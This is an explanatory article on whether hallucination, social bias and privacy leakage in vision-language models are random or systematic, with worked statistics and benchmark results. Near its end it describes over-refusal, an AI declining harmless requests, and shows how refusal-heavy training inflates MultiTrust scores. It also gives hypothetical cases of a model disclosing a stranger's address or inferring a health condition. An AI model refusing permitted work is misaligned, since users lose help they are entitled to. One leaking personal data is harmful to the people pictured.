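# Hallucination, Social Bias and Privacy Leakage in Multimodal Language Models: Random or Systematic?

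## What are hallucination, bias and privacy leakage in a model that reads images?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and charts, and answer questions about what a camera has recorded. The wider family of multimodal large language models includes systems that also take in sound or video. Researchers often study three kinds of failure in vision-language models. A model may describe something the image does not contain (hallucination), treat people differently according to the group they appear to belong to (social bias), or disclose personal data that it ought to protect (privacy leakage). It matters whether these failures are random or recur on the same kinds of picture and the same kinds of people, because a user can often catch a random error by asking again,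 but a systematic error is likely to reappear in the second answer.

An invented photograph can illustrate hallucination, bias and privacy leakage. A woman in a grey jacket sits at a desk with an open laptop in front of her. A letter beside the laptop legibly shows her name, her street address and the letterhead of a hospital's cardiology clinic.

### From photograph to answer

The photograph first passes through the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numerical features. Vo's textbook on these models, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), describes a common type of encoder that cuts the image into square patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. At that size, a photograph 1,024 pixels square yields 4,096 patches. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix and adds a code for the patch's position. A transformer, the kind of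 neural network also used in language models, then mixes information between patches, so the numbers for a patch of grey cloth also carry information about the sleeve and the person wearing it.

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, and it can't use the image features until a projection layer maps them into the same space. LLaVA, whose design many later models copied, does this with a single matrix (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*): H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's features, W the learned weights and H the "visual tokens". In Qwen3-VL, a model family from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025), the projection layer is a small two-layer network that also combines each two-by-two block of features into one token. The projection layer can be much smaller than the models it connects. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier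 Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) used a projector of about 50 million parameters to join an encoder of 400 million to a language model of 743 billion.

This conversion keeps more of the letter's detail when the image gets more tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists limits from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image. If the letter fills a twentieth of the photograph, it gets three or four tokens at the lowest limit and 56 at the highest. The same model might therefore fail to read the address at a low limit but read it easily at a higher one.

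The language backbone, the pretrained language model at the core of the system, now receives the visual tokens together with the user's question and writes the answer one token at a time. In Vo's notation, the probability of an answer t₁, …, tₙ given the visual tokens v is a product of steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Each token depends on the image and the text already written. At each step, the software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. When it draws at random, the same photograph and question can produce different answers. The software divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature makes the draw favour the most probable tokens more strongly, while a high one gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

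The formula also allows for an answer that depends very little on the photograph. A language backbone's training text includes a lot about desks, so it could answer "What is on the desk?" without an image, based on what desks usually hold. This expectation from training is the model's prior. Lee and colleagues measure it directly by asking the same model the same questions with the images removed, a control they call "blind".

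### How the parts learn to work together

Developers usually start with components that are already trained. The language backbone has learned to predict the next token from a very large body of text. The image encoder has often been trained on pairs of images and captions, with an objective that makes the features of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

The next step is to align image and text. Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix W, on 595,000 images with captions, until the language model could use the visual tokens. Qwen's training also starts with the projection layer alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images. It then moves to the whole model, on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed material, followed by further rounds with longer documents and videos.

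A model at this stage can continue a caption but is a poor assistant. Instruction tuning trains it to answer questions through supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on example requests paired with good answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues generated 158,000 examples with GPT-4, which they gave only text. From captions and the coordinates of objects, GPT-4 wrote conversations and detailed descriptions as if it could see the picture. An answer could therefore mention a detail that was plausible given the caption but absent from the photograph.

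The last stage in the classic order is preference training, which adjusts a model so that answers people (or another model standing in for them) ranked higher become more probable than those they ranked lower. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a separate reward model on the rankings, then tunes the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and learns directly from the ranked pairs. Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that aren't based on preferences. For example, Lee and colleagues show their model mathematics problems as images and reward it partly for reaching the reference answer.

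Many systems are still trained in this order. *LoopVL* (2026) presents a model that went through language pretraining, alignment, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) still calls LLaVA's two-stage procedure the standard recipe. But according to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), the field has increasingly moved from joining pretrained parts to including images from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the full version, native multimodal pretraining, in which one model learns from scratch on mixed sequences of image patches and text. Even then, the training objective scores only the prediction of text tokens, so the image matters only as far as it helps predict the text. A 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family goes further and has no vision encoder. Instead, a single matrix of 35 million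 parameters feeds image patches straight into the language model.

Developers can address the failures at several of these points. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind filtered certain personal information out of the training data. It also added examples of hedging and refusal at the instruction stage to reduce hallucination.

### Three failures, one photograph

A user asks a model to describe a photograph of a desk, and the model writes that a coffee mug stands next to the laptop, although the photograph shows no mug. This is a hallucination. If the user had asked "Is there a mug on the desk?", the answer "yes" would be a false positive.

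*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of the field by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), divides such errors by what the answer conflicts with. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the image. The mug is a wrong object, calling the grey jacket red gets an attribute wrong, placing the letter under the laptop gets a relation wrong, and reporting two letters gets the quantity wrong. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world. For example, the model might read the letterhead correctly but add that the hospital opened in 1920, when it opened in 1964. The photograph contains no evidence of the opening date, so a tester who checks answers only against the image would miss the mistake.

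The survey also defines hallucination formally. Let v be a procedure that checks an answer against the input and outside knowledge. The answer is hallucinatory if v assigns it a probability below a threshold ε. The definition is only as good as the checker, but it makes clear that someone has to choose how strict to be. For example, whether "charcoal" is a wrong colour for the jacket depends on v and ε.

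Social bias can take the form of a stereotyped judgement, in which the model attaches a trait to a person because of their apparent group. Suppose a user asks what the person in the photograph does for a living, and the model answers "She is probably a secretary." The user then submits a second photograph, identical except that a man of the same age sits in the chair, and the model answers "He is probably a manager." Each answer alone is an ordinary guess, but the pair shows the stereotype. Bias can also take the form of unequal treatment, which can occur without any stereotype appearing in the text. For example, both people might ask what salary to request for the same job, and the model might give the woman a lower figure without mentioning sex in either answer.

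Yang and colleagues write the fairness condition as an equation between averages:

E[S(f(X_A))] = E[S(f(X_B))]

Here X_A and X_B are inputs relating to groups A and B, f is the model, and S turns each answer into a number, such as the salary it recommends. The model counts as fair on this measure if the two averages are equal. The paper notes that other definitions are reasonable too, and this one doesn't account for tasks that give a reason for different answers. For example, the correct answer to a question about the usual range for a blood test may differ between a woman and a man. This is why social bias is defined as a difference in output tied to a person's apparent group *where the task gives no reason for one*.

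The survey's verbal definition is less helpful for finding out whether biased answers run in a consistent direction, because it describes biases as "systematic deviations" and so assumes that they do.

Now suppose a stranger finds the photograph online and asks the model where the woman lives. If the model reads the address off the letter and supplies it, that is the most direct form of privacy leakage. A model can also leak data from the conversation. The woman might have typed her phone number earlier to get help with a form, then asked for a summary to send to colleagues, with her contact details left out. A model that includes the number in the summary has leaked it. A model can also leak private information by inferring it. For example, it might see that the letterhead belongs to a cardiology clinic and say, without being asked, that she is probably being treated for a heart condition,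 even though the visible text doesn't say so. Finally, the model may reveal something it memorised in training. It might recognise her face and name her employer from a web page in its training data, even though that fact was in neither the photograph nor the conversation.

In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) separate privacy awareness from leakage. Awareness means detecting that the letter contains private information, and leakage means revealing it. A model could do well on awareness and still reveal the address when asked.

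### Three standards of correctness

A tester can check the mug against the photograph and the hospital's opening date against a reliable reference. Checking whether a statement is true is enough to identify a hallucination, but not to identify bias or a privacy leak.

The address is accurate, but giving it to the stranger is a leak. If the woman uploaded the photograph herself and asked the model to copy the address onto an envelope, the same answer would be what she wanted. Zhang and colleagues define privacy in terms of protecting personal data from "unauthorized requests", so a tester can't identify a leak from the photograph and the answer alone. The tester also has to know who is asking, what the person in the picture agreed to, what instructions the operator gave and, in some cases, what the law allows.

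Identifying bias requires a comparison, because even if the woman is a secretary, the model may have guessed this only from her sex. One pair of photographs is also weak evidence, because a model that samples its words at random might have answered "manager" for her on the next attempt. The equation therefore uses averages, and repeated trials are needed to tell a real difference from random variation.

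A single answer can involve more than one of these failures. If the woman is a surgeon, calling her a secretary is false as well as stereotyped. If the model misreads the house number, the stranger receives a real name and street with a hallucinated number. Research sometimes mixes these categories too. Yang and colleagues observe that most work on bias and fairness in multimodal models has actually studied image hallucination, so anyone comparing studies has to check what each one measured.

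### Why these are failures of trustworthiness

The three problems are judged by very different standards, but researchers usually justify studying them together on the grounds that all three concern trustworthiness, as distinct from capability. Capability is what a model can do, such as reading small print or solving a geometry problem from a diagram, while trustworthiness is whether people can rely on what it does when they use it. Zhang and colleagues divide trustworthiness into truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Yang and colleagues divide it more broadly into reliability, which is performing the intended function accurately and consistently, and responsibility, which is behaving in accordance with ethical principles and social values. Hallucination falls mainly under reliability, and bias and leakage under responsibility.

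Grouping these failures is also practical because the person harmed is often badly placed to notice them. A blind user who relies on the description cannot check whether the mug is there. A woman who receives a low salary figure does not see the higher figure the model gave a man. The person in a photograph may never learn that a stranger asked the model about her. The failures need not share a cause, and a model prone to one need not be prone to the others.

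Greater capability can reduce one of the three problems while worsening another. Qwen trained its model to read text in images using 30 million samples collected in-house, and extended its coverage to 39 languages. Better reading should reduce errors such as garbled letterheads, but it also allows the model to read and leak more private information, such as the address on a letter lying on someone's desk.

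Counting failures is not enough either. A model that declined every question about the photograph would not invent a mug, guess an occupation or disclose an address, but it also would not help the woman who wants her envelope addressed. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal. Because of it, a low failure count means little without the refusal rate, which is the share of requests the model declined.

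## What would make a failure random, and how can one tell?

Suppose a tester shows a vision-language model 1,000 photographs, asks one yes-or-no question about each, and counts 100 wrong answers. The prevalence of the failure in this set of photographs is 10%. From that figure alone, the tester can't tell whether the errors fell on those 100 photographs by chance or whether the model would get the same ones wrong again.

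How common a failure is does not determine whether it is systematic. One model might invent a coffee mug whenever a photograph shows an empty coaster on a desk, and never otherwise. If one photograph in 10,000 shows such a coaster, the failure is rare but systematic, and a company that sells coasters would run into it every day. Another model might get a small detail wrong in one answer out of ten, a different detail each time, on any picture. That failure is common and random. Prevalence also depends on which photographs are tested, since a benchmark with many empty coasters would make the mug failure look common.

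Four tests help determine whether a failure is random or systematic: whether it recurs when the tester repeats the same input, whether it clusters on similar inputs, whether the errors tend in the same direction, and whether it appears in other models. The results can conflict, and most real failures are partly random and partly systematic.

### Repeating the same input

Let p_i be the probability that the model fails on image i when the software draws its words at random, and let p be the average of p_i over all the images. Pick an image at random, run the model once, and write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The variance of that result is p(1 − p), and it splits into two parts:

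p(1 − p) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

Var(p_i) measures how much the probability of failure differs between images. E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is the sampling noise, the average variance between runs on the same image. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same law to tests of language models in general and calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance.

With a failure rate of 10%, the total variance is always 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, but very different models can have that variance. The difference between them matters in practice when a user runs the model five times on each image and takes the majority answer.

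| How the 10% arises | Var(p_i) | E[p_i(1 − p_i)] | Errors after a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image fails one time in ten | 0 | 0.09 | about 0.9% |
| 200 images fail half the time, the rest never | 0.04 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 100 images always fail, the rest never | 0.09 | 0 | 10% |

If each run fails independently one time in ten on every image, a majority vote over five runs is wrong only when at least three of them fail. The probability of that is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.0086, so about nine of 1,000 answers would be wrong. If 100 images always fail, voting changes nothing. Voting doesn't help in the middle case either, even though more than half of the variance is sampling noise, because a vote only strengthens whichever answer the model gives more often. On an image that fails 60% of the time, a vote of five would fail 68% of the time.

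Random failures can still be harmful. If a model has a 10% chance of revealing the address on a letter each time a stranger asks, the stranger has a 41% chance of getting it within five attempts. Asking repeatedly lets a user average out errors, but it also helps someone who needs the model to fail only once.

A tester can't observe p_i directly, but two runs per image are enough to estimate the split. The share of images that fail both times estimates the average of p_i², and subtracting p² from it gives Var(p_i). Among the 1,000 photographs, about 10 would fail twice if every image were equally risky, and 100 would fail twice if the same images always failed. Dividing Var(p_i) by p(1 − p) gives the share of the variance that lies between images, which equals Cohen's kappa between two runs of the model. Kappa is an agreement score that also works for comparing two different models.

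Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between runs for six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini3-Flash and Kimi-K3, in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*. Each image showed a single spiral with eight dots of different colours along it, and the model had to list the colours in order from a given starting point. People got this right about 99% of the time. Over three runs on 300 images, kappa between runs ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V, so in every model most of the variance was between images rather than between runs on the same image.

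Density explains part of this agreement, because the 300 spirals came in three densities and the tightest were much harder. If all spirals of the same density had been equally difficult, GPT-5.4's accuracy at each density would imply a kappa of about 0.40. The measured value was 0.78, so some spirals must have been harder for GPT-5.4 than others of the same density. When two runs of a model both failed on a spiral, they also gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, although eight colours can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

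### Why repetition at temperature zero proves little

A tester could also set the temperature to zero and find that all 100 errors come back on every run. This isn't strong evidence of a systematic failure, because at that setting the software always takes the most probable token.

Suppose the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 51% on one photograph and 49% on a nearly identical one. When the software samples from these probabilities, the two photographs fail about equally often. At temperature zero, one fails every time and the other never does. Every p_i becomes 0 or 1, the sampling noise disappears from the equation, and kappa between runs is 1 for any model, even one whose errors are scattered arbitrarily across images. This kappa shows only that the software is deterministic. To find out whether similar inputs also fail, the tester has to try them, for example the same desk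 from another angle, a different desk, or the same question in other words.

Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the tester measures. Wang points out that lowering the temperature shifts the average score, while averaging over many samples does not. Wang also calls a low temperature and a fixed random seed brittle ways to reduce noise, because they work only on the exact same model.

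### Arbitrary errors and learned errors

Errors that change from run to run probably have different causes from errors that stay the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call an answer a "confabulation" if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors, such as common misconceptions, that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data, and from systematic failures of reasoning.

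Their method for catching confabulations uses only text. It samples ten answers to a question and groups together those that mean the same thing, where two answers count as the same if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy over the groups:

H = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of an answer with meaning c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split evenly between G12C and G12D, H is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and the user has reason to be suspicious. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Entropy over the exact wording had an AUROC of only 0.691, because a model can phrase one correct answer in many ways.

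Semantic entropy can't flag a mistake that the model repeats ten times out of ten, and Farquhar and colleagues say that it doesn't help with systematically bad outputs. They still conclude that confabulations were a principal category of error in their models, because semantic entropy beat detectors that could in principle catch other kinds of error too. This evidence is fairly indirect and comes from models of the Llama 2 generation.

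Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds more directly in *The Detectability Gap*, again in text-only models. They asked four small models factual questions, sampled three answers to each, and kept the questions on which all three answers were wrong. They called an error a "Ghost" if at least two of the answers agreed and "Flickering" otherwise. Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the errors for Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the dataset, and 62% to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other two were diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. Ghosts made up 65% to 77% of the errors for LLaDA but only 16% to 30% for Dream.

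LLaDA and Dream also answered 600 of the same questions. They mostly failed on the same ones (the published counts imply a kappa of about 0.79). On the 347 questions that both got wrong, however, LLaDA mainly repeated one wrong answer in 69.8% of cases, while Dream mainly varied its answers in 63.7%. Asked for Dickens's final, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, and Dream gave three different wrong titles. So a question can be reliably hard for both models but produce a stable error in one and an unstable error in the other.

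The percentages are less reliable than the contrast between the models. Three samples are few, and when Darshan and colleagues drew eighteen for a subset of LLaDA's questions, about a fifth of the labels changed. The shares also depend on what counts as the same answer. Under the stricter rule that each answer must imply the other, LLaDA's share of Ghosts fell to between 20% and 44%, and Dream's to between 7% and 20%. Under either rule, a check that relies on disagreement between samples will miss many of the errors, and the share it misses varies by model.

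### Looking for clusters

A model that fails on an image in every run may fail only on that image. To usefully call the failure systematic, the tester needs a description of it that also covers other images. The simplest way to get one is to change a single property of the input.

*HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on two-character strings hidden in fields of coloured dots, like the plates opticians use to test for colour blindness. As a control, the models also saw the same kind of strings in plain white on black. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read every two-digit number in the plain version but only 0.4% of those in the dots. GPT-4.1, the best of the nine, fell from 100% to 33.6%. People read 99.4% of the dotted numbers. The failures therefore cluster on an easily described kind of image, and the control shows that the models can read digits.

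This works when the tester already suspects what the bad inputs have in common. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) built MultiMon, a system for finding the common property automatically. They define systematic failures as "generalizable, natural-language descriptions of patterns of model failures", and looked for them in the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Many image generators of the time used this encoder to process their prompts. If it represents two sentences with nearly the same numbers, the generator will produce nearly the same picture for both.

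MultiMon first searches a large collection of sentences for pairs that CLIP treats as almost identical but a separate text model treats as different, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". It gives the 150 worst pairs to a language model, which describes general kinds of failure that would explain them. A language model then writes new pairs from each description alone, and MultiMon measures how many of them CLIP also confuses.

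This last step matters because people can find a pattern in almost any list of 100 errors, but a pattern found by luck is much less likely to predict new failures. With GPT-4, MultiMon found 14 systematic failures, including trouble with negation, quantities and spatial relations. For 12 of them, CLIP confused at least half of the newly written pairs. When Tong and colleagues asked for likely failures without providing the examples, the language models named only two of the 14. The failures also carried over to five image generators, which made errors on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a baseline.

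These failures are old and come from systems that generate images, but the procedure of collecting errors, describing them and testing the description on new cases applies equally well to systems that read images. DASH, a later method, searches for groups of photographs that make vision-language models report objects that are not there.

### Looking for a direction

A model can also fail systematically by giving the same wrong answer to many puzzles. In *Hyperphantasia*, Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues (2025) gave models a grid of numbered dots and a list of dots to connect to form a number in calculator-style digits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the 100 medium, four-digit puzzles and answered "2023" to 60 of them. Qwen VL 2.5 7B answered "0123" to 26 of them. LLaVA-OneVision 7B answered "123" to half of the easy, three-digit puzzles.

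Although the puzzles were run at temperature zero, the objection to repetition at that setting doesn't apply, because the model gave the same wrong answer for 60 different images. The answer seems to come from the model's prior. The most common wrong answer differs between models, though Qwen VL 2.5 32B also answered "2023" to 25 of the medium puzzles. Such default answers are avoidable, since Sepehri and colleagues report that a preview of Gemini 3 Pro solved 96% to 98% of the same puzzles, depending on difficulty.

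In HueManity, by contrast, the wrong answers seem to have no consistent direction. Shown the letters "Wh" hidden in dots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "4726", Qwen VL Max answered "12", and LLaVA-13b produced a very long run of sequential numbers. Grover and colleagues describe such outputs as erratic, both across models and across images for a single model. It is unclear whether a model would give the same wrong answer if shown the same image again, since they ran the models at the providers' default temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 and did not separate out the sampling noise. Still, one can predict with near certainty that Claude 3.7 Sonnet will fail on a dotted image but have little idea what it will answer. The variance formula misses this difference because it counts every wrong answer as a 1.

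Newer models' errors also have a direction. In the spiral test, Hong and colleagues checked where each model first left the correct path. On the tightest spirals, GPT-5.4 failed on about 80 images in 100, and in 53 of those failures it jumped to a dot on the neighbouring turn. Qwen3-VL-235B did so in 80 of its 100 failures. Gemini3-Flash was an exception. It failed on about half of the tightest spirals but made this jump on only 3 images in 100. Engineers trying to prevent these errors could target the jump in most of the models, but would need a different target in Gemini3-Flash.

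For social bias, the direction of the differences often matters most. Suppose a model recommends different salaries to a woman and a man in 100 otherwise identical pairs of photographs. If the woman gets the lower figure in about 50 pairs, the model is inconsistent but favours neither sex. If she gets it in 65 or more, chance is a poor explanation, because 100 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly, in either direction, less than one time in 200. Counterfactual tests, which change only a person's apparent group, use this kind of comparison.

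### Comparing errors across models

If two models fail on the same photographs, the cause probably isn't an accident of one training run. But some overlap will always occur by chance, and the amount depends on how often each model fails.

Take two models that each make 100 errors on the 1,000 photographs. If their errors were independent, they would share 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10. Now suppose they share 60. Both are wrong on 60 photographs, exactly one is wrong on 80, and both are right on 860, so they agree on 92% of the photographs. Most of this agreement is unremarkable, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for it with Cohen's kappa:

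κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' accuracies. In the example, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A κ of 0 means that the models' failures overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same images.

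Kappa can mislead when the models differ a lot in accuracy. If one fails on 10% of the images and the other on 30%, kappa can't rise above 0.41, even if the weaker model repeats every error of the stronger one. A high kappa also has more than one explanation. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. For example, two models might both fail on a photograph because it is blurred.

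*HumanVQA* (2026) compares models with participants who either glimpsed an image before reading the question or knew beforehand what to look for. For the best-matched pairs of model and viewing condition, the kappa between model and participants is about 0.4. Among participants who knew what to look for, the kappa between one participant and the rest is 0.63. Models may share training data or a vision encoder with each other, but they reach 0.4 with people, who share neither with them. So a kappa of 0.4 between two models wouldn't, on its own, be good evidence of a flaw peculiar to AI.

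Recent measurements find overlap between the errors of vision-language models, though some of the figures need care. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three frontier models. In each pair, both models failed on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. In the worked example above, this ratio would be 60/140, or 43%, against 5% by chance. But two models that each failed at random on half of the questions would score 33%, so one needs the error rates to tell whether the ratio reflects a pattern. The paper's data on the reasons for failure are better evidence: when two models both failed, GPT-5 assigned their errors to the same category 71% to 76% of the time. The strength of this evidence still depends on how many categories there are and how common the largest one is.

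Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested whether models ignore the same images by blurring the part of each image that the question was about and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Across six models, the rankings of images by this measure had an average correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. The average was 0.51 within a model family and 0.37 between families, so the agreement isn't limited to closely related models. Ignoring an image doesn't always lead to an error, and on one benchmark Qwen3-VL made fewer errors on the images it was least sensitive to. But Zhang also shows six cases in which three models all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant region made almost no difference to any of them.

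However, *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, correlate strongly between open models of the same architecture and only weakly between different architectures. How often models share failures therefore seems to depend on both the task and which models are compared. A tester who finds the same error in three models from one family learns much less than one who finds it in three unrelated models.

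This also limits how much users can gain by asking several models and taking the most common answer. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combines 17 vision-language models, five of them from the Qwen2.5-VL family, on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. A weighted vote scores 86.70%, barely above the best single model at 86.29%, although choosing the right model for each question would give 95.06%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model is usually right but the majority outvotes it. A vote can also score below the best model. In a text-only test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. Models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

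## How common are these failures, and do they occur together?

Most of the experiments described so far measured one kind of error on one kind of image. To find out whether models that hallucinate also show bias and leak personal data, researchers have to test the same models for all three. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this with 21 models. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues extended the benchmark to 30 models and called it MultiTrust-X.

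### What MultiTrust tests

MultiTrust has 32 tasks covering five aspects of trustworthiness, each with two sub-aspects. Truthfulness covers errors that come from a model's own limits ("inherent deficiency") and errors that misleading inputs cause ("misguided mistakes"). Safety covers toxic output and jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into answering a harmful request. Robustness covers unusual inputs and inputs that an attacker has altered. Fairness covers stereotypes and "bias and preference", and privacy covers awareness and leakage.

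Many tasks need the image, such as asking whether an object is present. Others are text questions to which Zhang and colleagues attached a picture the model didn't need. They took the irrelevant pictures from a pool of 30 images of random noise, blocks of colour and ordinary photographs, and made the relevant ones with an image generator or by writing text into an image. If a model answers a text question differently when random noise is attached, the picture has interfered with a task that doesn't require vision.

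Claude 3 Sonnet answered 78% of a set of factual questions correctly from the text alone, 38% with an irrelevant picture and 32% with a misleading one. GPT-4 Vision's accuracy hardly changed in the same three conditions (86%, 84% and 82%). Misleading pictures lowered accuracy in 20 of the 21 models, so the effect is systematic in direction, though its size varies enormously. The one exception, MiniGPT-4-13B, sometimes gave no usable answer unless it had a picture.

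### How the results become one score

The tasks produce accuracies, refusal rates, correlations and ratings. GPT-4 supplied some of the ratings, and on a sample they correlated at 0.91 with people's. Zhang and colleagues convert everything to a scale from 0 to 100 on which higher is better. An accuracy stays as it is. For a rate of bad outcomes, such as the share of descriptions containing a stereotype, they subtract it from 100. Where they think a model ought to decline, the refusal rate is the score. They then combine the tasks in each sub-aspect. For the sub-aspects closest to hallucination, bias and leakage, the recipes are:

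| Sub-aspect | What makes up the score |
|---|---|
| Inherent deficiency | Average of four tasks: basic perception, reasoning about images, questions with extra instructions, factual questions with a helpful picture |
| Misguided mistakes | Average of three tasks: false statements in the question, visual illusions, misleading pictures |
| Stereotypes | Average of four: descriptions free of stereotypes, disagreement with stereotyped statements, accuracy in classifying stereotypes, refusal of stereotyped queries |
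| Bias and preference | Average of two refusal rates and the share of personal attributes with no significant link to judgements of job competence |
| Privacy awareness | 40% accuracy in spotting private information, 30% accuracy in spotting questions about it, 30% correlation with reference ratings of data uses |
| Privacy leakage | Average of three refusal rates |

MultiTrust-X's overall score is the unweighted average of ten sub-aspects, so it is a poor measure of any single failure. Questions about whether an object is in the picture are one of five parts of the basic perception task, which is one of four tasks in one sub-aspect, so they make up 1/200 of the total. A model that stopped hallucinating objects in this test, going from 80% to 100% on these questions, would raise its overall score by a tenth of a point.

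Refusals matter far more. A model that declined every request would score 100 for privacy leakage, even if it could not have read the letter. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one model on a dataset of mainly refusals, its overall score rose by 19 points while both of its truthfulness scores fell. The test for refusals is also rough. The basic list of phrases that count as a refusal includes "I'm sorry" and "cannot", but also "however" and "public". In the leakage tasks, a privacy warning counts too, so an answer that reveals the address and then advises discretion can pass.

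Averages can also hide the behaviour that a task was meant to expose. For the misleading pictures, Zhang and colleagues score each model by a weighted average of its accuracy without a picture and its accuracy with a misleading one. They state the weights as 70% and 30%, although the published scores match 80% and 20%. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 78% to 32% with a misleading picture, yet its score of 68.8 is slightly higher than the 68.4 of InternVL-Chat, whose accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%.

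### The spread of overall scores

Overall scores in MultiTrust-X run from 39.9 for mPLUG-Owl to 78.3 for GPT-4 Vision, with a median of about 56. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (76.7), GPT-4o (76.6) and Claude 3 Sonnet (72.8) come next. The best open model is Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision at 66.3.

The top four models on Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three proprietary models, Qwen-VL-Plus, Hunyuan-V and Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored between 59.6 and 63.5, below Phi-3.5-Vision and among the better open models. These scores support a narrower conclusion than Zhang and colleagues' claim that proprietary models are consistently more trustworthy than open ones. Gemini ranked where it did partly because the testers had switched off all its adjustable safety filters.

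A score of 78 doesn't mean that GPT-4 Vision failed 22% of the time on any particular task. The ranking is also out of date, because every model in it dates from 2024 or earlier. The results for individual tasks are more informative.

### Recognising an object and locating it

To test whether models know which objects are present, Zhang and colleagues wrote five yes-or-no questions about each of 50 photographs, two about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. They made the questions harder by choosing absent objects that often appear in such scenes, such as a ship for a picture of the sea, and present objects that were less prominent.

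Sixteen of the 21 models got more than 80% of these questions right, and the average was 81%. On questions about the type of scene, sixteen models also scored above 80%, and the average was 82%. The weakest models made little use of the images. "Yes" was the right answer to two in every five questions about objects, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 40%. MiniGPT-4-L2, which Zhang and colleagues flag for its preference for "yes", scored 40.8%. It scored 50% on questions about attributes such as colour, half of which had "yes" as the right answer.

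Performance fell sharply when models had to say where an object was. They had to return the coordinates of a box around it, and an answer counted only if the overlap between the model's box and the correct one exceeded half of the area that the two boxes covered together. This is fairly strict: a box of exactly the right size fails if it is a third of its width too far to the left. The results for three of the models show the contrast:

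| Accuracy (%) | Gemini Pro | InternLM-XC2 | InternVL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object present? | 80.8 | 93.2 | 88.8 |
| What kind of scene is it? | 70.0 | 88.3 | 86.3 |
| Where is the object? | 8.0 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 79.3 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Comparing attributes | 54.0 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
| Order of events | 52.5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

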